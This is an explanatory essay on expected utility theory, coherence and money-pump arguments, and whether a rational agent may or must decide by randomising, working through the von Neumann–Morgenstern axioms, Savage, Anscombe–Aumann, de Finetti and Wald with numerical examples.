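# Coherence arguments for expected utility and what they say about randomising

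## What are lotteries, expected utility and mixed strategies?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, an agent should score each possible result of an action, average the scores using the probabilities as weights, and take the action with the highest average. One common defence of the theory uses coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent whose preferences break certain conditions will accept choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.

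Expected utility theory seems to imply that an agent with coherent preferences would never decide at random. If one action has a higher expected utility than another, choosing between them by coin toss can only lower the expected utility compared with taking the better action. How much of this follows depends on the exact meaning of a few terms.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is one way things could turn out. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires the description of an outcome to include everything the agent cares about. So if an agent minds whether a person or a coin made the decision, the two cases have different outcomes, even if the prize is the same.

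A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. It assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. An operation with a 90 per cent chance of success is a lottery in this sense, and so is a sure thing, which gives a single outcome probability 1. The outcomes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries. The mixture pA + (1−p)B gives the agent lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise. If p = 1/2, the mixture is a fair coin toss between A and B.

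Agents rank lotteries by preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as finding it more desirable or choice-worthy, and being indifferent as finding the two equally desirable. Many economists instead define a preference as only a disposition to choose. The difference matters when an agent cannot compare two options. It will still pick one if it has to, so its preferences have no gaps on the economists' definition. But if preference is a judgement, the agent may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent. For now, we assume that the agent can compare all options.

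### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An expected utility agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. An agent meets this definition if some utility function reproduces its rankings in this way, even if the agent never does any arithmetic.

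If option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 6, a fair coin flip between them is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. A coin biased towards A is worth more, such as 9 when A has probability 3/4, but the value reaches 10 only when the coin always gives A.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive numbers like the 10 and the 6 from preferences over lotteries. The method needs a third outcome, C, which the agent likes less than B. We fix the scale by giving C the value 0 and A the value 10. We then offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a lottery between A and C, and adjust the chance of A until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at 0.6, then B is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. If we double every utility and add 1, A is worth 21, B is worth 13 and the coin flip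 is worth 17, which is still midway between A and B.

A ranking alone would not be enough. Someone who knew only that the agent likes A best and C least could give B a utility of 4 just as well as 6. But a fair coin flip between A and C is worth 5, so the agent should choose B if B's utility is 6 and the coin flip if B's utility is 4.

The options can themselves be gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is therefore worth 5, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. When A is such an act, "worth 10" means an average of 10 over the states of the world that the agent cannot control.

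Utility is also distinct from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that it makes sense for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many, so the pauper loses more utility on a bad draw than he gains on a good one. In the coin toss, the utilities of 10 and 6 already reflect an expected utility agent's attitude to such risks, so the agent values the toss at 8 whether it is cautious or thrill-seeking.

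### Pure and mixed strategies

The coin in the example is a lottery that the agent makes for itself. In game theory, a pure strategy is a plan that fixes one action for every situation the player can distinguish. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws once, before play begins. A single choice between A and B has two pure strategies, taking A and taking B, and a mixed strategy for every probability of taking A between 0 and 1.

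Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, imagines an agent with a drawer full of coins, each with a different known bias. The coins must be uncorrelated with the facts that determine the options' outcomes. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a long connection and a short one, which a delay to the first flight would make her miss. A coin that landed on "short" exactly when the first flight was on time would be very valuable, but only because it carried information about the flight. On Zollman's account, an agent adopts a mixed strategy when it chooses to be less certain of its own action than it could be. Someone who is uncertain what she will order for lunch tomorrow only because she hasn't thought about it yet is therefore not randomising.

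### Coherence arguments and the money pump

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of axioms is an expected utility agent. Their proof doesn't show why anyone should satisfy the axioms, which is what coherence arguments are meant to do. The general form of these arguments is that an agent who violates some condition will follow one plan when another available plan would have served it strictly better. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) calls the worse plan a "dominated strategy".

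A money pump is the best-known case: a foreseeable sequence of choices in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson tells a version that goes back to a paper of 1955 by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A university dean has three contracts on his desk:

- X, a full professorship at $5,000
- Y, an associate professorship at $5,500
- Z, an assistant professorship at $6,000

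The candidate prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small loss of pay. But he also prefers Z to X, because Z pays much more. He starts with X. The dean lets him swap X for Z in return for $20, then Z for Y for another $20, then Y for X for another $20. The candidate now holds the contract he began with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

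No utility function fits these preferences, because X's number would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. The pump is meant to show that the preferences have a problem beyond not fitting a utility function. It assumes that someone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a small amount to get the preferred thing, which is hard to deny if the preference is real.

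The story as it stands is weak, though, because a candidate who knew the dean's whole plan could avoid the loss. Suppose, as in Gustafsson's formal version, that only the last swap carries a fee. The candidate can foresee that if he accepts Y, he will then pay to get X back and end up with X minus the fee. He prefers Z to that, so he takes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps Z without paying anything.

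Gustafsson's repair changes the order of the offers. The dean first invites the candidate to pay a small fee, keep X and leave. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers a free swap of X for Y, and if he refuses again, a free swap of X for Z. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take Z, since he prefers it to X. The middle offer is then in effect a choice between Y and Z, and he would take Y. That makes the opening offer a choice between X minus the fee and Y. He prefers X to Y by more than the fee, so his foresight leads him to pay, although he could have kept X for free by refusing all three offers.

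He could still escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then sticking to that plan. Gustafsson answers that sticking to it at the last offer would mean choosing X while preferring Z, all things considered, and that choosing against one's own preference in this way is irrational. The argument therefore assumes that an earlier plan gives no reason, by itself, to act against a present preference. Many people will accept this assumption, but it concerns rationality over time and does not follow from anything about the three contracts.

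Even a successful money pump shows only that the candidate must give up his cyclic preferences. Any of the six strict orderings of the three items without a cycle would protect him from the dean. Philosophers also dispute how much of expected utility theory such arguments can support. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) complains that writers on AI safety often cite theorems according to which any agent that does not act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He holds that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from axioms and does not involve anyone losing money.

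### Permitted, required and strictly preferred

If A is worth 10 and the coin toss is worth 8, an expected utility agent that can take A will not toss. Yet people toss coins over restaurant dishes and even jobs. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, adds cases that are easier to defend: players in games of conflict, scientists who assign patients to treatments by lot, and learning algorithms that add noise to their choices in order to explore. He contrasts these with the Bayesian view, on which an agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is unsure of and maximises expected utility. He writes that this procedure "never requires randomization and often prohibits it". Whether rational agents ever randomise, and whether a theorem forbids it, depends on which of three claims is at issue.

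The weakest claim is that randomising is permitted, meaning that a toss is an acceptable choice. This is plainly true if B is worth 10 instead of 6. Tossing any coin in Zollman's drawer is then worth 10, the same as A or B, so the agent may take A, take B or toss. Writers disagree about how often such ties occur. Montaigne thought that some difference, however slight, always favours one option, and Leibniz held a similar view.

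Randomising is required only if nothing else would be acceptable. A tie between two options doesn't make it required, because choosing either option outright is also acceptable. The usual example is Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally good piles of hay. Icard points out that, as far as decision theory is concerned, the donkey can break the symmetry in any way, though some philosophers have thought it needs a random device. Zollman adds that coins make the donkey's problem larger, since they turn two equally good options into infinitely many.

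An agent has a strict preference for randomising when it ranks a mixture above every option that goes into it. There is nothing odd about the agent in the original example preferring the coin to B, by 8 to 6. It would have a strict preference for randomising only if it also preferred the coin to A. If an agent with such a preference ought to choose what it likes best, it is required to randomise. But an agent can be required to randomise without having this preference. For example, a law may oblige an official to draw lots between tied candidates, and she may obey it without caring about the draw itself.

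Watching someone toss a coin will not usually reveal whether they are indifferent between the options or prefer to randomise, because tossing a coin between two options worth 10 each is consistent with expected utility theory. It is more informative to know what they would give up for the toss. Zollman observes that people go to extra effort to flip a coin, and that they often want a fair coin rather than a biased one. Indifference explains neither behaviour, since an indifferent agent has no reason to make that effort or to care about the coin's bias.

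## What do the coherence theorems prove about mixtures?

An expected utility agent values a coin toss at the average of its options' utilities by definition, but the definition doesn't explain why an agent's preferences should fit an average. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives the averaging from axioms about how an agent ranks lotteries.

### The four axioms

Let A ≻ B mean that the agent prefers A to B, and A ~ B that it is indifferent between them. In the form that textbooks now use, the axioms are:

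- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some probability p at which B ~ pA + (1−p)C.
- **Independence:** A ≻ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p above 0.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences like those of the job candidate with three contracts. Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even a tiny chance of it for any possible gain.

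Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a 30 per cent chance of tea, with water otherwise, to a 30 per cent chance of coffee, with water otherwise. The reasoning behind the axiom is that the agent will end up with only one drink. If it gets water, its choice of lottery made no difference, and if it doesn't, choosing the tea lottery gets it tea instead of coffee. So the chance of water gives it no reason to change its ranking.

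The notation also assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, which means that the agent cares about the final probability of each outcome and not about the number of draws. If a lottery gives a 50 per cent chance of a ticket, and the ticket gives a 50 per cent chance of a prize, the agent must treat this as a 25 per cent chance of the prize. Anyone who defines a lottery as a probability distribution over outcomes has already accepted this assumption, because the two-stage lottery and the single 25 per cent chance are then the same lottery.

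The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, meaning that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when EU(A) is at least EU(B). The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so any other function v that represents the same preferences in this way has the form v = ku + c, where k is positive and c is any number.

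*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalises the theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The mathematics is undisputed, but people disagree about whether a rational agent has to satisfy the axioms and what follows if it does.

### How the axioms produce a utility function

The proof is easiest to follow when there are finitely many outcomes. It starts with the method used earlier to find B's utility. A is now the best outcome, with utility 1, and C is the worst, with utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. For B it was 0.6, so u(B) = 0.6.

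Suppose a lottery gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. Because the agent is indifferent between B and 0.6A + 0.4C, independence implies that replacing B with that mixture makes the lottery no better or worse. Reduction then lets us combine the probabilities, so the agent gets A with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68 and C with probability 0.32.

We can treat every lottery in the same way, so each one is equivalent to some chance of A with C otherwise. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a larger chance of A to a smaller one. To compare two lotteries, we therefore only need to compare two chances of A. The lottery above beats B for certain, because 0.68 is more than 0.6. And the number 0.68 is just the lottery's expected utility:

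0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68

The averaging thus comes from replacing outcomes with equivalent lotteries.

The same construction shows why the function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Any other function v that represents these preferences must match the indifference at 0.6, so v(B) = 0.6v(A) + 0.4v(C). Choosing numbers for A and C therefore fixes the value of B and of everything else.

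### Why an average never exceeds the best option

Suppose A and B are now any two lotteries. If A gives an outcome o with probability A(o), and B gives it with probability B(o), then the mixture gives it with probability pA(o) + (1−p)B(o). Multiplying by the utilities and adding up over all outcomes gives

EU(pA + (1−p)B) = p EU(A) + (1−p) EU(B)

This is what it means for expected utility to be linear in the probabilities. If A is the better lottery, the mixture's expected utility is lower than A's by (1−p) × [EU(A) − EU(B)].

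The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero only if the coin always gives A or the two lotteries are equally good. With any number of options, a mixture is never better than the best one, and it matches the best one only if every option with a positive probability is equally good.

If all the scores are positive, we can square them and still rank the lotteries correctly. The earlier values of 10 for A, 6 for B and 8 for the fair coin toss would become 100, 36 and 64. The toss would no longer be halfway between A and B, but it would still be between them. So the claim about randomising depends on the agent's preferences rather than on the exact average, and we can prove it without using numbers.

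### The proof from independence

Let M be the mixture pA + (1−p)B, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has a strict preference for randomising, so that M ≻ A and M ≻ B. Then

M = pM + (1−p)M ≻ pA + (1−p)M ≻ pA + (1−p)B = M

and the agent prefers M to itself, which is impossible.

A diner who can't decide between fish and lamb makes the steps easier to see. She claims that a fair coin toss between the dishes is better than either dish. Consider three arrangements, each of which starts with the toss of a coin:

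- If heads, she gets a further toss between fish and lamb. If tails, she gets the same further toss.
- If heads, she gets fish. If tails, she gets the further toss.
- If heads, she gets fish. If tails, she gets lamb.

The top two arrangements differ only on heads. She prefers a toss to fish, so by independence she prefers the top arrangement to the middle one. The bottom two differ only on tails, and since she prefers a toss to lamb, she prefers the middle arrangement to the bottom one. By transitivity, she prefers the top arrangement to the bottom one. But both give her fish or lamb with probability ½ each, so by reduction they are the same lottery.

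The argument also works for longer menus. If a mixture were better than each of five dishes, we could start with the mixture on every branch and replace it with a different dish on one branch at a time. Each replacement would make the lottery worse, and after five replacements we would be back at the mixture.

The proof uses only part of what the theorem assumes. It requires independence in one direction, from a preference between two lotteries to a preference between mixtures that contain them. It also requires that strict preference be transitive and that the agent not prefer anything to itself. It requires reduction because otherwise M and pM + (1−p)M could be different things, and someone who enjoys gambling might well prefer two draws to one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered whether their axioms excluded a pleasure in gambling for its own sake, and thought the rule about successive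 draws came closest to doing so.

The proof doesn't assume completeness. It uses only comparisons that the agent has by assumption and those that follow from them. Completeness does allow a stronger conclusion, because if the agent can compare A and B, whichever it likes at least as much as the other is also at least as good as M. If the agent can't compare A and B, it may be unable to compare M with either of them. M is then still not better than both, but it may be that neither A nor B is at least as good as M.

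The diner could try to reject independence by saying that fish chosen by a coin is a different meal from fish she orders herself. That would be a dispute about how to describe the outcomes. The proof can't settle it, because the proof applies only once we have fixed the descriptions and the agent's preferences over the outcomes, so described, satisfy the conditions.

### Independence is more than the result requires

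An agent can violate independence and still never want to toss a coin. Suppose a traveller is choosing between a ski trip and a beach holiday, and can pack for only one. Either trip is worth 1 with the right clothes and 0 with the wrong ones. If she chooses a trip outright, she packs for it and gets 1. If she packs and then lets a fair coin decide, she has an even chance of having the wrong clothes, so the toss is worth only ½.

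Her ranking of the trips breaks independence. She is indifferent between skiing and the beach, so replacing one with the other in a lottery should make no difference, but it does: a toss between skiing and skiing is worth 1, and a toss between skiing and the beach is worth ½. Her violation makes mixtures worse, however, so she has no strict preference for randomising. (If we describe the outcomes more fully, as skiing in ski clothes, skiing in beach clothes and so on, she is an ordinary expected utility agent.)

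A weaker condition, called betweenness, is sufficient to exclude a strict preference for randomising between two options that the agent ranks. According to betweenness, if A ≻ B, then A is better than any proper mixture of A and B, and the mixture is better than B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list of axioms contained this condition outright, split into two parts. The modern list derives it from independence:

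A = pA + (1−p)A ≻ pA + (1−p)B ≻ pB + (1−p)B = B

So an agent that satisfies either list values a mixture of a better and a worse lottery somewhere between the two. Independence is easier to defend as a starting point than betweenness, because its justification concerns what the agent gets on each branch of a lottery, whereas betweenness comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### What continuity adds

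A patient might rank treatments by her chance of survival and compare costs only when the chances are equal. She would not accept any additional risk of death to save money. This violates continuity, so no single utility function can represent her preferences by its average. Her preferences still satisfy independence, and she gains nothing by tossing a coin between two treatments, because the toss only averages their survival chances or, if those are equal, their costs.

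Continuity is therefore needed for the utility function but not for the result about mixtures, though it need not be assumed directly. *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch 2025) shows that an agent with complete, transitive preferences that satisfy independence has a utility function if there are enough cases of indifference. With three possible prizes, indifference between one pair of different lotteries is enough. With more prizes, the condition requires a larger set of equally good lotteries that differ in enough directions. The patient does not meet this condition because she is never indifferent between different lotteries. If the three outcomes are surviving with her savings, surviving without them and dying, any two different lotteries over them differ in her chance of survival or her chance of keeping her savings.

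The geometry behind Bauch's proof helps show what independence does to mixtures. Each lottery over the three prizes is a point in a triangle with a prize at each corner, and points nearer a corner give that prize a higher probability. The mixtures of A and B are the points on the straight line between them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between two points. By independence, it is also indifferent between all the points on the line through them, out to the edges of the triangle. The lotteries on any parallel line are also equally good, so parallel lines of equally good lotteries cover the whole triangle. The agent prefers lotteries on lines further in one direction.

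A straight line from A to B either crosses the parallel indifference lines always in the better direction, crosses them always in the worse direction, or stays on one of them. The best point is therefore at one of the ends, unless every point is equally good. For a mixture of A and B to be better than both, the indifference lines would have to bend.

Real agents might satisfy the axioms only roughly, so it matters whether a small violation could lead to a large preference for mixing. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) contains two relevant results for complete and continuous preferences, one for slight departures from the reduction of compound lotteries and the other for slight departures from independence. In both cases, some score ranks the lotteries as the agent does and stays close to an expected utility function, although the guarantee is weaker for departures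 from independence.

An agent that departs only slightly from expected utility can have only a slight preference for randomising. Suppose the agent's score is always within 0.01 of an expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of a mixture cannot exceed that of the best option in it. The agent's score could be 0.01 too high for the mixture and 0.01 too low for the best option, so the mixture can score at most 0.02 higher than that option.

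### Other theorems about rational choice

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a lottery as given. Discussions of coherence often cite four other results, which treat probabilities, and therefore coin flips, differently. These are Bruno de Finetti's betting argument from the 1930s, Abraham Wald's theorem about statistical decisions from the 1940s, Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954, and a simpler relative of Savage's theorem that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963.

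| Result | Premises | Conclusion | What follows about mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | The agent ranks acts, each of which has a consequence in every state of the world. The ranking satisfies a list of axioms, including the sure-thing principle | The agent maximises expected utility, with probabilities for the states that come from its own preferences | The coin is part of the state, so tossing it is one more act |
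| Anscombe and Aumann | The agent ranks acts that give a lottery in every state. The ranking satisfies independence for mixtures of acts, along with other axioms | The same as Savage's | A mixture is never better than every act in it |
| De Finetti | The agent will buy or sell any bet at its stated price | Prices that break the laws of probability expose the agent to a sure loss | Nothing, because the result concerns prices and not the choice of an act |
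| Wald | The utilities are fixed, there are finitely many states, and the available rules include randomised ones | Every undominated rule maximises expected utility for some probabilities over the states | A randomised rule can be undominated, but it ties with the rules that it mixes under those probabilities |

Savage's framework has no special operation for mixing. A state of the world describes everything the agent is uncertain about, including how any coin will land. Tossing a coin between acts A and B means choosing an act R that has A's consequences in states where the coin lands heads and B's in states where it lands tails.

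The sure-thing principle plays the same role here as independence does for lotteries. It requires the agent, when comparing two acts, to ignore the states in which they have the same consequences. Suppose the agent likes A at least as much as B, and learning how the coin landed would not change this. A and R differ only if the coin lands tails, when R gives B, so the agent likes A at least as much as R. If the coin carried information, as in the case of the traveller whose coin always matched her flight delay, learning how it landed would change the agent's preference, and R could be better than either A or B.

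Savage also needs a very large set of states, because one of his axioms requires that the agent can divide the world into events as improbable as it likes. A long series of coin tosses is a natural way to supply such events. Coins can thus help measure the agent's probabilities, even though the theorem gives the agent no reason to decide by tossing one.

Anscombe and Aumann distinguished uncertainty with given probabilities, which they called a roulette wheel, from uncertainty without them, which they called a horse race. Suppose two horses are running, Red and Blue, and an agent can choose a ticket that wins a prize if Red wins or one that wins it if Blue wins. To avoid relying on an uncertain judgement about the horses, the agent could toss a fair coin between the tickets, which gives a 50 per cent chance of the prize whichever horse wins. An agent that satisfies the axioms has some probability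 q that Red will win. If the prize has utility 1, the tickets are worth q and 1−q, and at least one of these is ½ or more. The coin toss is worth exactly ½, so it is never better than both tickets. The proof from independence also applies here, with A and B as acts instead of lotteries.

De Finetti's argument is much narrower and covers only the prices people put on bets. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she has paid $1.10 for a certain $1. This kind of sure loss is called a Dutch book, and agents avoid it by making their prices obey the laws of probability. The argument can fix the price of a bet on a coin relative to other bets. But someone whose prices obey those laws could still choose the worst dish on every menu, or toss a coin for every decision, without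 exposing herself to a Dutch book.

### Why Wald's theorem includes randomised rules

Wald's theorem is closest to the idea that a coherent agent avoids dominated strategies. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The theorem takes utilities as given, rather than starting from axioms about preferences over lotteries, and assigns a randomised rule its average utility in each state.

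Take a farmer who must choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry:

| Choice | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 3 | 0 |
| Crop B | 0 | 3 |
| Crop C | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin toss between A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, because each does worse than C in one kind of year. Yet C never maximises expected utility. If the probability of a wet year is q, then A is worth 3q and B is worth 3(1−q), and one of these is always at least 1.5. Without randomised rules, C would be an undominated choice that no expected utility agent would make, and the theorem's conclusion would be false. The coin toss removes this counterexample because it is better than C in both kinds of year.

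An expected utility agent doesn't need the coin, because for any given q, crop A or crop B is at least as good as the toss. But the toss is not dominated, meaning that no other choice beats it whatever the weather, since A beats it only in a wet year and B only in a dry one. When q is ½, the toss, A and B are all worth 1.5, so an observer who sees only the toss can interpret it as the choice of an expected utility agent who considers wet and dry years equally likely.

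### From axioms to losses

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then a utility function represents them. An agent that no utility function represents must therefore break at least one axiom. For example, the diner who strictly prefers the coin toss breaks independence if she satisfies the other conditions in the proof. The theorem does not show that she will lose anything by doing so. Money-pump arguments for independence are meant to show such a loss, but they need additional premises about how an agent behaves over time.

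The utility function can't supply the missing argument either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists representation theorems among the main arguments for expected utility theory, but their force comes from the axioms. We assigned the utilities from the agent's existing preferences. If we then told the agent to prefer fish to the coin toss because fish has a higher expected utility, we would be citing its own preference as the reason for that preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged something close to this when they remarked that they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which taking averages is legitimate.

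*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a post responding to Thornley's claim that no such theorems exist, states a conjecture that would lead directly from dominance to expected utility, and refutes it in the general case. The conjecture concerns games with one player, who has perfect memory and may face infinitely many turns. A hidden state settles everything the player is uncertain about. The outcomes are only partially ordered, so some pairs may not be comparable. The conjecture is that if a strategy does not maximise expected utility under any choice of probabilities and utilities that respects the order, another strategy dominates it.

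The counterexample is a bet in which the hidden state is a whole number. The player may refuse to play and get a neutral outcome, or may name a whole number. The outcome is bad if the player names the hidden number and good otherwise. Refusing is not dominated, because any number the player names could be the hidden one.

But refusing never maximises expected utility. Suppose the good outcome is better than the neutral one by g, and the neutral outcome is better than the bad one by b. Compared with refusing, naming a number that has probability q of being the hidden one changes expected utility by (1−q)g − qb, which is positive whenever q is less than g/(g+b). There are infinitely many whole numbers and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so some number has a probability below that threshold, however large b is.

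A commenter objected that this notion of dominance is too demanding. A player who turns down every good bet because losing is possible seems to be making a mistake, even though no other strategy does at least as well in every state. The author agreed that the condition might be too ambitious, but pointed out that the complete class theorem uses the same one. The condition is also hard to replace. Saying that the player refused a bet with good odds assumes that the player has odds, which is part of what the theorem was supposed to establish.

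The author claims that the conjecture follows from the complete class theorem for games that last a single turn. This version must need a further assumption, such as a finite list of actions, because otherwise the player could name the number in one move and the counterexample would still apply. The author leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns.

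## May an expected utility agent decide by tossing a coin?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are conditions on preferences. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) applies the term "VNM-rational" to a preference relation over lotteries, not to a way of choosing. Getting from a ranking to an action requires a further rule. The usual rule is that the agent takes an option that no other available option ranks above. If one option ranks above all the others, the agent must take it. If several tie for the top, the agent may choose among them by any method, including tossing a coin.

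### Tossing between equally good options

Suppose a traveller values a short flight at 1 if she makes her connection and at 0 if she misses it, and her chance of missing it is 20 per cent. The short flight has an expected utility of 0.8. If a longer route is worth 0.8 for certain, she can book either one or toss a coin to decide, whatever the coin's bias, and her expected utility is 0.8 in every case. A small change can break the tie. If a new forecast raises the chance of a missed connection to 21 per cent, the short flight is worth 0.79 and she should book the longer route. Tossing a fair coin would lower her expected utility by only 0.005, half the difference between the options.

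Zollman points out that an agent that tosses a coin between options it values equally has nothing to regret afterwards, because whichever option it gets is worth as much as the toss was. But if an agent strictly prefers randomising, then once it sees that the coin has selected A, it likes A less than the toss and would like to toss again.

Sometimes only some of the options are tied for best. Icard describes an experiment with four participants, two of whom have the one attribute that the researcher thinks could affect the result. She learns most if she treats one participant with the attribute and one without it, and leaves the other two as controls. There are four ways to do this, and she may draw lots among them. But if she draws two of the four names from a hat, she has a one in three chance of running a less informative experiment, because two of the six possible pairs put both people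 with the attribute in the same group.

*Making decisions* (2025), a set of university course notes, recommends choosing among tied options with equal probability, for two reasons. The first is that an opponent may be trying to predict the choice, but such an opponent can change what the options are worth, so this is no longer a simple tie. The second is that the utilities may contain small errors, but this doesn't give an expected utility agent a reason to toss a coin. If the agent has no idea which of the two options the errors favour, it expects to lose as much by tossing as by taking either option outright. Tossing helps only if the errors happen to count against the option it would otherwise have taken.

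Icard cites two papers on whether Buridan's donkey needs a random device, one by Nicholas Rescher (1959) and one by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser (1977). Unlike Montaigne, they accept that real ties occur. Always taking the pile on the left would serve the donkey as well as tossing a coin.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, found it difficult to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". He meant this as a practical remark, and as such it is plausible. When the stakes are high, even a small difference in the chance of success matters, so it is worth thinking for longer before concluding that two options are equally good. But if a patient choosing between two operations has done this and still finds them equally good, the importance of the decision is no reason not to toss a coin.

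### Why a dealer can't exploit the tosses

A dealer cannot turn an expected utility agent into a money pump just because the agent tosses a coin to break ties. Suppose the agent holds ticket A, values tickets A and B at 10 each, and tosses a coin whenever the dealer offers to exchange one for the other. However often it swaps, it always holds a ticket worth 10. If the dealer asks for a fee worth 0.1, the agent compares 10 with 9.9 and refuses without tossing, because the options are no longer tied.

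The dealer could try offering B for A for free, and then offering A back for B plus the fee. The agent might accept the first offer, but it would refuse the second, because B is worth 10 to it and A minus the fee is worth 9.9. Since its ranking is complete and it is indifferent between A and B, it must prefer B to A minus the fee.

The same reasoning covers any finite sequence of offers, even with chance events in between, as long as the agent remembers its earlier choices and the offers don't depend on how it breaks ties. At the last choice, the agent takes an option with the highest expected utility. The value of reaching that choice is the same however it breaks a tie there, so it can work out the value of each option at the previous choice, and so on back to the start. The plan it follows is worth as much as the best available plan. In a money pump, it would end up with A minus the fee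 when it could have kept A, and that plan is worth less than the best one.

### What it costs to give a worse option a chance

When one option is better, any chance of taking the worse one lowers the agent's expected utility. In *Lawful Uncertainty*, Yudkowsky (2008) discusses a well-known psychology experiment in which participants predicted the colour of cards turned over in a random order, 70 per cent of them blue and the rest red. Someone who always guesses blue is right 70 per cent of the time, but participants tended to guess blue only about as often as blue cards appeared, a pattern known as probability matching.

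Suppose a participant guesses blue at random 70 per cent of the time. The guess and the card are both blue with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both red with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The participant is therefore right 58 per cent of the time. More generally, someone who guesses blue with probability g is right with probability

0.7g + 0.3(1−g) = 0.3 + 0.4g

This is highest when g is 1. Each guess of red reduces the number of correct answers by 0.4 on average, so 300 of them in a thousand rounds reduce it by 120. At five cents per correct answer, the participant earns $29 instead of $35.

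Yudkowsky argues that participants don't need to guess red to look for a pattern in the cards. They see each card whatever they bet, so they can test a pattern in their heads while still betting on blue. In other cases, what someone learns depends on what they choose. In an example of Icard's, a diner can only find out how good an unfamiliar dish is by ordering it, and it may be worth risking one meal for the sake of later ones. If so, she should order the dish because that has the highest expected utility once later meals are included. If she could work out the best plan for trying dishes, she would not need a coin to carry it out.

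Varying one's guesses is also different from randomising them. Suppose the deck has seven blue cards and three red ones, and the experimenter doesn't put drawn cards back. After six blue cards and one red, one blue card and two red ones remain, so the participant should switch to guessing red. This switch responds to information and involves no randomness.

The best way to guess can also depend on how the prize is awarded. If the participant must name all ten colours in advance and wins only if every one is right, guessing blue throughout is certain to fail. She has to include three reds, which can be placed in 120 ways. Each arrangement is equally likely to be correct, so she may draw lots among them or write one down.

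If the experimenter instead replaces each card and reshuffles, guessing blue every time is best even for this prize. It wins with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent, for random matching.

### Common misreadings of the theorem

Popular accounts often present the theorem as a result about behaviour. According to *Why you must maximize expected utility*, if you follow certain axioms, "your behavior is described by a utility function". *VNM expected utility theory* likewise starts from how people "behave". Readers could easily conclude that expected utility agents are deterministic, so that anyone who knew an agent's utilities and probabilities could predict its every action.

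An agent's utilities and probabilities don't determine its choice when two options have the same expected utility. If two flights tie in this way, one traveller may always book the shorter flight while another with the same utilities and probabilities tosses a coin. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) states that an optimal policy can be random, but there is always a deterministic policy that is equally good.

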